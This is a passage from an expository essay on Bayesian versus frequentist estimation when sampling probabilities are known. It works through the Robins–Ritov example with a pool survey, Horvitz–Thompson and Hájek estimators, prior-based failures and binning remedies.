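(999,500/12 + 500/18) / 1,000,000² ≈ 0.000000083,

and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.0003. The true value of 0.6 is some 350 standard deviations away.

No set of answers could have moved the estimate far from 0.5. It would have been 0.50008 if all 500 people had said yes and 0.49992 if all had said no. A uniform prior for each kind of resident has the same effect as having already heard one yes and one no from residents of that kind, so the statistician is in effect adding two million imaginary interviews to the 500 real ones.

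*Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024) describes the same problem in a standard default prior for sorting observations into categories. With three observations and about a thousand categories, the prior adds half an imaginary observation to each category. A category that contains two of the three real observations then gets a probability of only 0.005. Berger fixes this by shrinking the imaginary observations until they add up to one.

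The same priors failed in the earlier survey, which had no lottery, so the lottery did not cause this failure. A competent Bayesian would notice the problem and change the prior.

### A prior with an unknown common mean

The obvious change is to use the fix that worked for the 100 patients in the LessWrong essay. The statistician puts a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on a common mean, m, and then, given m, an independent prior with mean m on each θ(x). This prior treats the kinds of resident as exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change it. Answers from one kind now affect the estimates for all the others, and with a million kinds, ψ is practically equal to m.

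If staff interview at most one resident of each kind, the probability of a yes in any interview, given m, is simply m. The likelihood of m is therefore m⁴²⁰(1 − m)⁸⁰, and the posterior mean is

(420 + 1) / (500 + 2) ≈ 0.839.

The posterior standard deviation is about 0.016, so the truth is more than 14 standard deviations away. This estimate is off by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the first, even though its prior is much more reasonable.

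A larger survey would not bring the estimate any closer to 0.6 as long as the kinds of resident still greatly outnumbered the interviews. Datta and Polson show that the estimate heads for

ψ + cov(θ, π) / (average of π),

where cov(θ, π) is the covariance across kinds, the average of θ(x)π(x) minus the product of the two separate averages. In the pool survey the average of θπ is (0.81 + 0.03)/2 = 0.42, and the product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The covariance is 0.12, and dividing by 0.5 gives an error of 0.24. The estimate therefore heads for 0.84, the share of yeses among the people interviewed.

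That error is the selection bias, the difference between the average recorded outcome and the average outcome in the whole population. The prior implies an opinion about it that the statistician never stated. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2023) shows that when there are very many unknowns, a prior that treats the outcomes and the recording process as unrelated usually puts nearly all its probability on selection bias being close to zero.

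The pool survey shows how strong this hidden opinion can be. If each θ(x) is drawn without regard to π(x), high and low values fall almost equally on nearby and distant residents, and over a million kinds the differences cancel. Suppose the values of θ(x) have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their common mean. The standard deviation of π is 0.4, so before any interviews the selection bias has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about

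0.3 × 0.4 / (√1,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.00024.

The actual bias of 0.24 is a thousand of these standard deviations from zero. Widening the prior for m does not help, because m is the overall level and the mistake is about how θ varies with π.

A covariance like this can arise without malice. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* gives the example of a telephone survey. The old pick up the phone more often than the young, so the survey will overstate support for anything the old like more.

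### Why a constant sampling probability causes no trouble

If π(x) is the same for everyone, its covariance with θ is zero and the bias disappears. Suppose the lottery in the pool survey selects each resident with probability 1/2. On average, staff interview 250 nearby residents, of whom 225 say yes, and 250 distant ones, of whom 75 say yes. The prior with a common mean now gives 301/502, or just under 0.60.

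Robins and Wasserman credit this case to Ericson, who showed in 1969 that with π(x) = 1/2 everywhere, a certain exchangeable prior gives a posterior that converges to ψ at the root-n rate. Recording every outcome is the same case with π(x) = 1. When π(x) is constant, the residents whom staff interview are a simple random sample, so their average is an unbiased estimate of everyone else's.

With constant π, the Bayesian estimate even does better than Horvitz–Thompson. Its standard error is about 0.022, against 0.029 for Horvitz–Thompson, which divides by the expected number of interviews instead of the actual number.

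π doesn't have to be constant for the exchangeable prior to work well, as long as it is unrelated to θ. Datta and Polson simulated surveys of 100 units with 1,000 strata, in which π ranged from 0.01 to 0.99 and θ varied independently of it. The mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson was between three and eight times that of the exchangeable estimate, depending on the range of θ. When they made θ rise with π, the exchangeable estimate came out too high.

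Suppose 420 of the 500 people interviewed say yes. The sample proportion, 0.84, is an excellent estimate of ψ if π is 1/2 everywhere, but it may be far too high if π is 0.9 for nearby residents and 0.1 for distant ones. The likelihood for θ and the posterior under the exchangeable prior are the same in both cases, so neither can be used to tell which case applies.

### Smoothness in many dimensions

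Neither prior reflects the fact that similar people tend to want similar things. Sims objected that we learn so little from the interviews only because we haven't required θ to be smooth. If θ is smooth, a small change in x makes only a small change in θ(x), so an interview with one resident is also evidence about residents with similar features.

This works well with one feature. If x is just age, 500 interviews spread over 80 ages give about six for each age, and the estimate for people aged 43 can also use interviews with people aged 42 and 44. The statistician can then average the estimates over the ages of everyone in the city, so it doesn't matter that staff interviewed too many people of some ages.

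With thousands of features, nobody has near neighbours. Suppose x consists of 10,000 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight-line distance between two residents is about √(10,000/6), or 40.8, and varies little from pair to pair. For a typical resident, the closest of the 500 people interviewed is about 40.1 away, less than 2% closer than the average one. To learn anything about the resident from that interview, the statistician has to assume that θ hardly changes over a distance of 40. Since nearly everyone in the city is about that far from everyone else, this comes close to assuming that θ is the same for everybody, which gives 0.84 again.

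Robins and Wasserman point out that more dimensions require more smoothness, and that so much smoothness introduces a huge bias. They add, in fairness to Sims, that he was answering the textbook version, which did not mention high dimensions.

A strong assumption helps if it is true. Ritov and colleagues note that if θ belongs to a smooth family with a few parameters, the Bayesian estimate has the root-n rate and beats Horvitz–Thompson. The pool survey is an easy example for anyone who guesses that only distance matters. With a uniform prior on the chance for each half of the city, the estimates are 406/452 and 16/52. Their average is 0.603, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

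Real surveys may not offer such an obvious feature. Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, imagine a health insurer that needs to know what share of its patients will have a heart attack in the next year, so that it can plan hospital beds. It has 300 possible risk factors for each patient. An epidemiologist has followed 5,000 patients for a year and, because heart attacks are rare, oversampled those who seemed at high risk. The sampling probability is therefore a known but complicated function of 300 variables. It is also likely to be higher where the risk is higher, because the epidemiologist used the medical literature to judge who was at risk. Nobody can divide the patients into two or three groups within which the sampling probability can be ignored, and any simple model of the risk is almost certainly wrong.

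### Weaknesses of Horvitz–Thompson

Robins and Wasserman chose the Horvitz–Thompson estimator because it is simple. They list three faults: it can exceed 1, it uses X only through π(X), and it can be very inefficient.

The inefficiency is visible in the pool survey, where the 15 distant residents who said yes supply a quarter of the total. If 20 had said yes, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 0.65 instead of 0.60. The estimate can also exceed 1. If everyone in the city would use the pool, every interview ends in a yes, but the standard error is still about 0.07 and roughly half of all surveys give an estimate above 1. An estimate of 0.93 would be hardly more sensible than 1.07, since nobody said no.

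The most famous attack on the method is an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu, which Berger retells. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Three years ago an elephant named Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer says he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this estimate is biased. They compromise on a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

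The lottery picks Sambo, and the owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The statistician explains that the correct Horvitz–Thompson estimate is Sambo's weight multiplied by 100/99, which makes the estimated weight of the whole herd about that of one elephant. The owner asks what the estimate would have been if they had picked Jumbo, the biggest. The statistician loses the job after answering that it would have been Jumbo's weight multiplied by 4,900.

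Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 200 tonnes, as proved, but neither possible estimate is close to that.

Berger stresses that Basu was attacking the argument that an estimator must be good because it is unbiased, not the everyday use of Horvitz–Thompson. Unbiasedness alone would be an equally poor defence of the estimator in the Robins–Ritov example, but there the lower limit on π and the large sample together limit the estimate's error. The circus example has neither safeguard, because it samples only one elephant and has selection probabilities of 1/4900.

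Jaroslav Hájek's reply to Basu, which Datta and Polson describe, was to use the estimator in a ratio. The circus has a list of the old weights, so the owner can multiply the old total by the ratio of the chosen elephant's new weight to its old one. This gives a sensible answer whichever elephant the lottery picks. If Jumbo has grown by 5%, the owner estimates that the herd has too. For the pool survey, the same approach divides the sum of the weighted yeses by the sum of the weights of everyone interviewed, instead of by n. If everyone says yes, the estimate is then exactly 1. In the original survey, this change only lowers the standard error from 0.0405 to 0.0400.

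A better repair, which Robins and Wasserman take from Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999), also uses the other features. The statistician uses the people interviewed to fit a logistic regression, a standard model for the chance of a yes. Its predictors are any features that look useful, plus 1/π(x). The estimate of ψ is the average of the fitted chances over the whole population, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

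The extra term protects the estimate if the rest of the regression is wrong. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood makes the errors (actual answers minus fitted chances) add up to zero when each is weighted by 1/π(x), the Horvitz–Thompson weight. So in a large sample, the average of the fitted chances over the city is close to right, even though they may be wrong for particular kinds of resident.

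In the pool survey, a regression with a constant and this one extra term is enough. Since 1/π(x) takes only two values, the fitted chances exactly match the shares in the two groups, which are 405/450 = 0.9 for nearby residents and 15/50 = 0.3 for distant ones. Their average is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.033 instead of 0.04. Most of the remaining error comes from having only 50 interviews in the distant half of the city, and the staff could reduce it by changing the lottery to visit more of those residents.

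## Why ignoring the sampling probabilities fails, and whether a Bayesian must ignore them

The two priors in the pool survey gave bad estimates, and Robins and Ritov proved in 1997 that no prior that leaves out π works for every possible truth. Any estimator of ψ that does not use π, Bayesian or not, fails to be uniformly consistent. Its error also cannot reliably shrink in proportion to any power of 1/n, however small the power. Robins and Wasserman add that the theorem holds in a neighbourhood of every pair of functions π and θ, so the failures occur throughout the model.

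### Two cities with the same data

Ritov and colleagues prove the main idea with two situations that nobody can tell apart without π. To adapt their proof to the pool survey, suppose staff know forty yes-or-no features of each resident instead of twenty. A resident drawn at random is then equally likely to be any of about 1.1 trillion kinds, and ψ is the average of θ(x) over these kinds.

The designer of the lottery groups the kinds into pairs that differ in only one feature, such as whether the resident wears glasses, and tosses a fair coin for each pair. If it lands heads, the kind with glasses has a 3/4 chance of a visit and the kind without has a 1/4 chance. If it lands tails, the chances are reversed.

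In the flat city, θ(x) is 5/8 for everyone, so ψ = 5/8. In the matching city, θ(x) equals π(x), which is 3/4 for one kind in each pair and 1/4 for the other, so ψ = 1/2.

Consider a statistician who does not know how the coins landed. For any resident, the chance of an interview is the average of 3/4 and 1/4, or 1/2, in both cities. The chance of an interview that ends in a yes is

1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16 in the flat city, and

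½ × (3/4 × 3/4) + ½ × (1/4 × 1/4) = 5/16 in the matching city.

That leaves a 3/16 chance that a resident is interviewed and answers no, again in both cities. So staff can't learn which city they are in from a single resident. They could learn something from two residents of the same pair, because the same coin toss decided both their chances. But if staff draw 1,600 residents from 550 billion pairs, the probability that any two come from the same pair is about two in a million.

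An estimator that ignores π must therefore give practically the same distribution of estimates in both cities. Any estimate of 9/16 or more is wrong by at least 1/16 in the matching city, and any estimate of 9/16 or less is wrong by at least 1/16 in the flat city. So in at least one city the estimator is wrong by that much about half the time or more. This failure rate is an average over the coin tosses, so some particular set of tosses must give a rate at least as high. If staff draw more residents, the estimator fails again in a city with more features, so no single sample size is enough for every possible city.

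The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can distinguish the cities because it uses π. On average, the survey turns out like this:

| | Flat city | Matching city |
|---|---|---|
| Residents drawn | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Interviewed, said yes | 500 | 500 |
| Interviewed, said no | 300 | 300 |
| Yeses where π = 3/4 | 375 | 450 |
| Yeses where π = 1/4 | 125 | 50 |

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is (375/0.75 + 125/0.25)/1,600 = 0.625 in the flat city and (450/0.75 + 50/0.25)/1,600 = 0.5 in the matching city, with standard errors below 0.03. The prior with a common mean gives 501/802, or about 0.625, in both cities.

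### What the proof depends on

In the original version of the proof, x is a single number between 0 and 1, and the pairs are the two halves of very short intervals. The problem can therefore arise even in one dimension, provided θ and π can change abruptly between neighbouring values of x. If either function is smooth enough, a statistician who does not know π can learn what they need from nearby residents. Ritov and colleagues show that if neither is smooth enough, no consistent estimator exists when π is unknown. A Bayesian whose prior for θ does not involve π does the same calculation whether or not π is known, and so does not use the knowledge that makes the problem solvable.

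The number of pairs must also be much larger than the square of the sample size. Otherwise the sample may contain matches, just as two people in a fairly small crowd often share a birthday. Ritov and colleagues require only that the number of pairs grow faster than the sample size, which is not quite enough. With twenty features there are about 524,000 pairs, and a sample of 1,600 residents would include two or three matches on average. With forty features, staff would have to draw about a million residents to expect one match.

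### Success with prior probability one

A result that goes back to Joseph Doob seems to contradict this. In the version that Ritov and colleagues prove, if some estimator is uniformly consistent at a certain rate, then the posterior from any prior is consistent at that rate for a set of truths with prior probability one. Horvitz–Thompson is uniformly consistent at the root-n rate, so the posterior under the common-mean prior should also concentrate around ψ at that rate, even though it ignores π.

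A thought experiment shows why the result is true. Suppose the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is within 0.08 of ψ at least 95% of the time, whatever θ is. Draw a function θ from the prior, simulate a survey of a city with that θ, and then draw a second function, θ*, from the posterior. Given the data, θ and θ* have the same distribution, because the posterior is the distribution of θ given the data. The estimate is therefore also within 0.08 of the average of θ* at least 95% of the time. At least 90% of the time it is within 0.08 of both averages, so they differ by at most 0.16. Draws from the posterior therefore usually have an average close to the true ψ.

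All these percentages are averages over functions drawn from the prior. A city that the prior would almost never produce hardly affects them, so the posterior can fail badly there without contradicting the theorem. The city in the pool survey is an example, because its θ is 0.9 near the site and 0.3 far from it, whereas functions drawn from the common-mean prior have almost exactly the same average in both halves.

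Under a continuous prior, every individual function has probability zero, including the true one. A Bayesian therefore can't dismiss such cities as far-fetched just because their functions have probability zero. Ritov and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the functions in their examples are exceptional in any other sense.

They also show how easily a natural prior can rule out something ordinary. Take k unknown numbers and give them independent normal priors with mean 0 and a common standard deviation τ, which is itself unknown and has an exponential prior. The shape of the collection can be described by the average fourth power of the numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. This ratio is 3 for a normal distribution, 1.8 for numbers spread evenly over an interval, and 1 for two equally common values. Using 100,000 simulations,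 Ritov and colleagues estimated the prior probability that the ratio is below 2.5:

| Number of unknowns | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.0025 |
| 5,000 | negligible |

Being unsure about τ does not help, because the ratio stays the same if every number doubles. Someone who chose the normal distribution for convenience probably had no opinion about fourth powers, yet with 500 unknowns they are 99.75% certain that the numbers are not evenly spread. A proof that a method succeeds with prior probability one should reassure us only as much as certainties like this do.

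### Would learning π change a belief about θ?

All these failures involve priors that leave out π, but Bayes' theorem allows a prior that links θ(x) to π(x). The argument for leaving π out is that a prior that represents a person's beliefs should depend on π only if learning π would change what that person believes about θ.

Ritov and colleagues give an example in which learning the sampling probabilities π would not change the prior. A university plans a detailed survey of its students' academic interests and chooses π using everything it knows about the students. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate the share of students who are firstborn. The statistician first receives the list of sampled students and their features, and writes down a prior for the chance that each kind of student is firstborn. If the university then reveals π, the statistician has no reason to revise the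 prior, because the university was not thinking about birth order when it chose π.

This is harder to argue when the designer cares about the outcome. The epidemiologist who oversampled patients at high risk of a heart attack had read the medical literature, so a high π(x) suggests that an expert expected a high θ(x). Robins and Ritov's answer, which Robins and Wasserman summarise, is that the Bayesian should first ask the designer for their reasoned opinions about θ, without asking about π. Under certain conditions, π then adds nothing, because it could be evidence about θ only through the designer's opinions. Someone who has heard the epidemiologist's views on smoking, age and blood pressure would then learn nothing more about heart attacks from finding out which patients the epidemiologist oversampled.

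This works if the designer can say everything they know. With 300 risk factors, however, the epidemiologist's opinion about θ is a function of 300 variables, as π is, and they may never have put it into words. They might say only that older smokers are at greater risk, while choosing probabilities that reflect years of experience with unusual combinations of symptoms. Then π is still evidence about θ after the interview. If the epidemiologist does describe their opinion completely, the Bayesian's new prior for θ will contain much of the information that was in π. The argument shows that a Bayesian can often justify a prior that is independent of π, but not that this prior would be flat or exchangeable.

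### Independent beliefs about related functions

Robins and Wasserman also point out that a Bayesian can hold independent priors for θ and π while being certain that the two functions rise and fall together. Independence means only that learning one function would not change the Bayesian's beliefs about the other. For example, a statistician may be sure that people near the pool are keener to use it, and that the lottery gives them a higher chance of a visit because travel is expensive. Learning whether the exact chances were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.8 and 0.2 would not change the statistician's view of how much keener the nearby residents are.

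Two independent functions can still be strongly related by chance. According to Ritov and colleagues, Harmeling and Toussaint objected in 2007 that if someone chooses θ and π independently, an accidental correlation between them is very unlikely. Ritov and colleagues reply that this depends on how the functions vary. Their example is two independent random walks, each moving up or down by one unit at every step. The correlation between the two paths averages zero over many repetitions, but in any one repetition it could be almost anything between −1 and 1, however long the walks are. This is because each path tends to drift, and two drifting paths usually look related.

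The same can happen in a city. If a million kinds of resident have independent values of θ(x) and π(x), the correlation between the functions has a standard deviation of about 0.001. But if both functions depend only on which of ten equally large districts a person lives in, the standard deviation is 1/√9, or about 0.33. A statistician who didn't know that districts mattered would treat the million kinds as independent and expect a correlation close to zero.

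Ritov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two pictures taken at random from Matlab's collection, one of a simulated jet of fluid and the other of a human spine. They treated the brightness of the jet's pixels as unknown and estimated the total. The number of noisy measurements of each pixel depended on the brightness of the corresponding pixel of the spine. Although the pictures were chosen at random, they happened to be correlated. In 500 simulations, a Bayesian estimate that ignored how the spine determined the measurements had a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.009 for the simple frequentist estimate. When every pixel had the same amount of measurement, the Bayesian estimate was very slightly better, with an error of 0.0071 compared with 0.0072.

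### Treasure, spies and adversaries

So8res, the LessWrong commenter who compared Bayesian probability to a Carnot engine, thinks the theorem requires the wrong thing. So8res retells the example as a game about an island. A company digs for treasure at random points, and an investor wants to know what share of the island has treasure under it. The company keeps its results secret, so the investor hires spies. A spy's chance of learning the result at a given point is known and depends on how much cover the point has. Here θ(x) is the chance of treasure at point x, π(x) is the spies' chance of success there, and ψ is the share the investor wants to know.

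So8res argues that the investor should learn little about the rest of the island from a few hundred reports if the amount of treasure can vary wildly from point to point, and more if nearby points are similar. In either case, the investor learns as much as they should given their prior. Uniform consistency requires success on every possible island, including those where the treasure lies in just the pattern that misleads this investor. So8res thinks only someone facing an adversary needs such a guarantee.

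Suppose an adversary knows that spies succeed 90% of the time on the open beach and 10% of the time in the jungle. To make the island look rich, the adversary would bury treasure under the beach and leave the jungle empty. An investor who suspects this should treat π as evidence about θ, so their prior ought to link the two functions. So8res sees no failure of Bayesian reasoning here, because a sensible prior includes π whenever there might be an adversary and can safely leave it out otherwise.

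So8res compares the match between θ and π to two people tossing fair coins forever and getting the same sequence. A reasonable prior gives this a probability of zero if the coins are independent. Someone who wants to allow for it anyway can give a small probability to a hidden connection between the coins, and that probability will grow if the tosses keep matching.

This is a good reply to the proof with two cities. In the matching city, θ agrees with the results of 550 billion coin tosses, which would require either an adversary or an extremely unlikely coincidence. The proof shows that a guarantee is impossible, but not how often surveys will encounter such a city.

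The reply is less convincing about the pool survey, where staff visit nearby residents because travel is cheap, and nearby residents want the pool because it is near. Distance links the two functions without anyone trying to mislead. The epidemiologist was trying to help. Another commenter objected similarly that problems with known, complicated sampling probabilities come up constantly in causal inference, and that every statistician wants the right answer from a reasonable amount of data. The same commenter claimed that almost any π that varies would defeat the Bayesian. That claim is too strong, because if π is unrelated to θ, the exchangeable prior does well and can easily beat Horvitz–Thompson.

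The frequentist estimate converges on the right answer, although So8res also doubted this because the data contain so little information about θ. The two-line proof that Horvitz–Thompson is unbiased and the formula for its variance together show this. The estimate doesn't require knowing θ at the places nobody observed. Similarly, we can learn a lot about an election result from a poll of 1,000 voters, even though we learn almost nothing about how any particular other voter will vote. Horvitz–Thompson adjusts such a poll for unequal chances of being included.

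Robins and Ritov also consider a demand that sounds more modest than success in every study. A statistician who gives a 95% interval for the treatment effect in each randomised trial they analyse might want the intervals to get shorter as trials get larger, and at least 95% of the intervals over their career, on average, to contain the truth. Robins and Ritov prove that a statistician who ignores the randomisation probabilities cannot guarantee both, and they construct an interval that does so by using those probabilities. A Bayesian whose priors are right on average over a career will also be right about 95% of the time, but a guarantee that doesn't depend on priors is useful to anyone unsure of theirs.

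So8res also answers the argument about questioning the designer. If the designer of the island game admits that someone hid the treasure where the spies rarely succeed, So8res argues, the investor will update on that. The new prior for θ may be independent of π and still lead to the right answer for this particular π. That is correct if the admission describes the hiding places in enough detail. If it reveals only that the treasure's location is linked to π, the investor still has to look at π to find out where the treasure is likely to be.

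So8res and the critics agree that a prior without π fails when θ and π are related. So8res is willing to put π into the prior whenever a relationship is possible, which defends Bayesian inference by giving up the assumption that θ and π are independent.

### Independence as a strong belief

Linero criticizes the same assumption on Bayesian grounds. A Bayesian can ignore how the data came to be recorded if two conditions hold. First, R and Y must in fact be independent given X, which is true in the pool survey because a lottery decides the visits. Second, the prior must treat the unknowns that govern the outcomes as independent of those that govern the recording. Linero calls the combination Bayesian ignorability. The condition on the prior is the reason the pool survey's selection bias of 0.24 was about a thousand prior standard deviations from zero, even though the condition looks like a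 harmless way to admit that one knows of no connection between the two sets of unknowns.

This belief gets stronger as θ gets more separate values. In the pool survey, the selection bias, or gap, is an average over all kinds of resident in which θ(x) is multiplied by 0.8 near the site and by −0.8 far from it. Suppose θ has N separate values, each with an independent uniform prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.289. The gap then has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.289/√N. The statistician can reduce N by dividing each half of the city into fewer, equally large groups and giving each group a single chance:

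| Separate values of θ | Prior standard deviation of the gap | Distance of 0.24 from zero, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.163 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0073 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00023 | 1,040 |

A gap of 0.24 is unremarkable with two groups but practically impossible with a million, even though the statistician has only recorded more features and has learned nothing about swimming. Linero finds this suspicious, since measuring more features is little reason to change one's beliefs about the total bias.

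Linero explains the pattern with what he calls the orthogonality principle. We can treat each function, minus its average, as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each kind of resident. The correlation between two functions is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two random arrows on a flat page can easily point in similar directions, but in a space with a million dimensions they are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, which makes the correlation nearly zero.

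More sophisticated priors can have the same problem. A Gaussian process prior makes θ smooth by giving similar people similar values. Linero measures how many separate quantities such a prior effectively contains. In a standard version, where the distance over which people count as similar equals the typical spread of each feature, the number is 3^(P/2) for P features, or about 16 for 5 features and 59,000 for 20. In Linero's simulations with 250 people, a prior of this kind that ignored π worked well with 5 features but failed completely with 20.

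Sparse priors, which assume that only a few features matter, do not avoid the problem either. Suppose a statistician has 1,000 unrelated features and expects about 5 to affect the outcome and 5 to affect the sampling, choosing each set independently. The probability that the two sets have no feature in common is then 0.975. If the effects are additive, this is also the prior probability that there is no selection bias.

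A strong prior does little harm if the data can correct it, but here they often cannot. The preprint of Linero's paper reports simulations with 200 people and 1,000 background variables that could influence both an exposure, such as the dose of a drug, and its outcome. One standard prior treated the two influences as independent. When they were in fact related, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 0% to 19% of the time, depending on the setting. When they were unrelated, the intervals contained it 90% of the time, and the prior gave the most accurate estimates of any Linero tried. So the prior works well for a person who really believes there is no bias.

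The problem is milder if the features are strongly correlated. If 300 risk factors mostly reflect five underlying variables, such as age and general fitness, the prior for the selection bias behaves more as if there were five features than 300. Functions that vary only by district can be related by chance for the same reason.

Linero's result is compatible with Robins and Wasserman's remark that independent beliefs allow related functions. A statistician who expects nearby residents to be keener can centre θ(x) on 0.8 near the site and 0.4 far from it, which makes the expected gap 0.16 instead of zero. But if the million values still vary independently around those centres, the statistician is almost certain that the gap is very close to 0.16, and will be just as slow to change their mind if it is really 0.24.

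A different prior could leave out π and still allow for a large gap under a few lotteries, but not under many, because the variance of θ(x) across the city is limited. Suppose each lottery gives half the kinds of resident a 0.9 chance of a visit and the other half a 0.1 chance. Let v(x) be 1 where the chance is 0.9 and −1 where it is 0.1, so the gap is 0.8 times the average of θ(x)v(x). For any set of lotteries that are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of these averages add up to no more than the variance of θ(x), which is at most 1/4 because θ(x) lies between 0 and 1.

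Suppose that being open-minded about a lottery means giving its gap a prior standard deviation of at least 0.12, so that a gap 0.24 away from the expected one is at most two standard deviations out. The average of θ(x)v(x) must then have a standard deviation of at least 0.15, and so a variance of at least 0.0225, which goes into 0.25 only 11 times. Someone who writes a prior without knowing π can therefore be this open-minded about at most 11 of the uncorrelated lotteries. With twenty yes-or-no features there are more than a million uncorrelated lotteries, since the designer can pick any set of features and favour the residents who have an odd number of them.

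Most of those lotteries are silly, and 11 may be enough for a city that always samples by distance or age. But the prior is unlikely to have allowed, by luck, for a rule that an epidemiologist builds from 300 risk factors. A statistician who wants to keep an open mind about the bias from that rule has to look at the rule before writing down the prior.

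## Bayesian solutions that use the sampling probabilities

In the pool survey, the prior with a common mean gives an estimate of about 0.84 when the true share is 0.6, because it does not account for the probability of a visit, which was 0.9 for nearby residents and 0.1 for distant ones. Bayesians have proposed several ways to use these probabilities. The proposals differ in accuracy and in whether anyone could sincerely hold the beliefs they require.

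### Grouping residents by their chance of a visit

The exchangeable prior works well when π(x) is the same for everyone. A statistician can therefore sort the kinds of resident into groups with equal π(x) and use an exchangeable prior separately in each group. Among residents whose chance of a visit is p, the share of yeses in the interviews heads for

E[π(X)θ(X) | π(X) = p] / E[π(X) | π(X) = p] = p × E[θ(X) | π(X) = p] / p = E[θ(X) | π(X) = p].

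The p cancels, leaving the true average of θ(x) in the group, however much θ(x) varies within it.

The pool survey has two groups, one for each half of the city. With a uniform prior on each group's mean, the estimate of ψ is 0.603, with a standard error of about 0.033. A statistician who guessed that only distance matters would get the same estimate, but grouping by π does not require that guess. The epidemiologist's patients have 300 risk factors each, and this method replaces them with a single number, the probability that the study included the patient.

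Horvitz–Thompson has a standard error of about 0.041 because it divides by the expected number of interviews. Suppose staff interview 60 of the 500 distant residents instead of the expected 50, and 18 say yes. Horvitz–Thompson counts these as 180 yeses out of 500, or 36%. The estimated group mean is 18/60, or 30%, apart from the small effect of the prior.

Grouping also distinguishes the flat city from the matching city, which no estimator can do without π. In the flat city, the answer is yes in 375 of 600 interviews in one group and 125 of 200 in the other, so both shares are 0.625. In the matching city, the shares are 450/600 = 0.75 and 50/200 = 0.25, and their average is 0.5.

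If π(x) takes thousands of different values, few residents share the same one, so the statistician has to group similar values into bins. Sims suggested this in a 2012 follow-up to his first paper on the example. As Datta and Polson describe it, he divided the range of π into segments within which θ and π are unrelated, and gave θ a single value in each. The statistician may also have to estimate what share of the population belongs to each segment, using the features of everyone drawn. That includes the 500 residents whom nobody visited, who dropped out of the earlier Bayesian calculations. In the pool survey, estimating these shares would raise the standard error only from 0.033 to about 0.035.

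The bins need to be narrow. Suppose π(x) is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and θ(x) equals π(x), so ψ is 0.5. With all the residents in one bin, the estimate converges to 0.607, an error of 0.107. Four equally wide bins reduce the error to about 0.009, and eight reduce it to about 0.002.

A less convenient θ could cause larger errors, but the errors are bounded. Within a bin, the error is the covariance of θ and π divided by the average of π. In a bin of width w, the standard deviation of π is at most w/2, and that of θ is at most 1/2, so the covariance is at most w/4. With 80 bins of width 0.01, this keeps the error in ψ below 0.01 for every possible θ. The method does not assume that similar residents want similar things, because the people interviewed in a narrow bin are almost a simple random sample of it.

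With too many bins, the problem of the million flat priors returns on a smaller scale. If staff draw 1,000 residents and use 80 bins, the bin with the lowest chances of a visit will contain only one or two interviews. A uniform prior on each bin's mean adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to every bin. If everyone in the city would use the pool, the estimate would be only about 0.84 with 80 bins, compared with about 0.98 with eight. A better prior would favour similar means in neighbouring bins, so that estimates for bins with few interviews would also use data from other bins.

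### Binning in a simulation

J. K. Ghosh proposed a different use of bins in 2015. His estimator is Horvitz–Thompson with each π(x) replaced by the average π in its bin, so it still divides by a chance of being interviewed rather than by the number of interviews. In the pool survey, where each bin would contain only one value of π, it would give the same answer as Horvitz–Thompson, with the larger standard error.

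Datta and Polson included Ghosh's bins in their 2026 simulations. They compared Horvitz–Thompson, Hájek's ratio version, Hájek's version with bins, and the exchangeable estimate, which they take from a 2010 paper by Li. In the main experiment, where θ was unrelated to π, they ran 100 surveys of 100 units for each range of θ, with π rising in equal steps from 0.01 to 0.99 over 1,000 strata. These are the typical errors, calculated as the square roots of their mean squared errors:

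| Range of θ | Exchangeable | Hájek with bins | Hájek | Horvitz–Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.108 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.149 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.176 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.151 |

The design is unfavorable to Horvitz–Thompson because it allows very small π. A unit with a 0.01 chance of being recorded counts as 100 units if its outcome is 1, so in a survey of 100 it adds 1 to the estimate. For θ between 0.6 and 0.9, the variance formula gives a typical error of 0.172, close to the simulated 0.176. If π had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the formula would give 0.122, still twice the error of the exchangeable estimate.

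Datta and Polson then made θ depend on π. They let π run from 0.1 to 0.9 and set θ(x) to the average of π(x) and a random number, so that ψ was 0.5. The two Hájek estimates avoided the upward bias of the exchangeable one, and the version with bins had the lowest mean squared error of the four. By the bias formula, the long-run error of the exchangeable estimate is 0.053. In surveys of 100 units, that is smaller than the random error of about 0.07 that comes from having only about 50 recorded outcomes, so the bias looks fairly harmless. With 10,000 units, the random error would be about 0.007, but the bias would still be 0.053.

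They also prove that the exchangeable estimate is consistent, by approximating its mean and variance in large samples. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the mean approaches ψ if θ and π are uncorrelated across strata. Unlike the corresponding result for Horvitz–Thompson, the proof does not require a positive lower limit on every π(x). But it assumes that the correlation that makes Robins and Ritov's example difficult is absent, and it does not cover the estimator with bins, which did best when that correlation was present.

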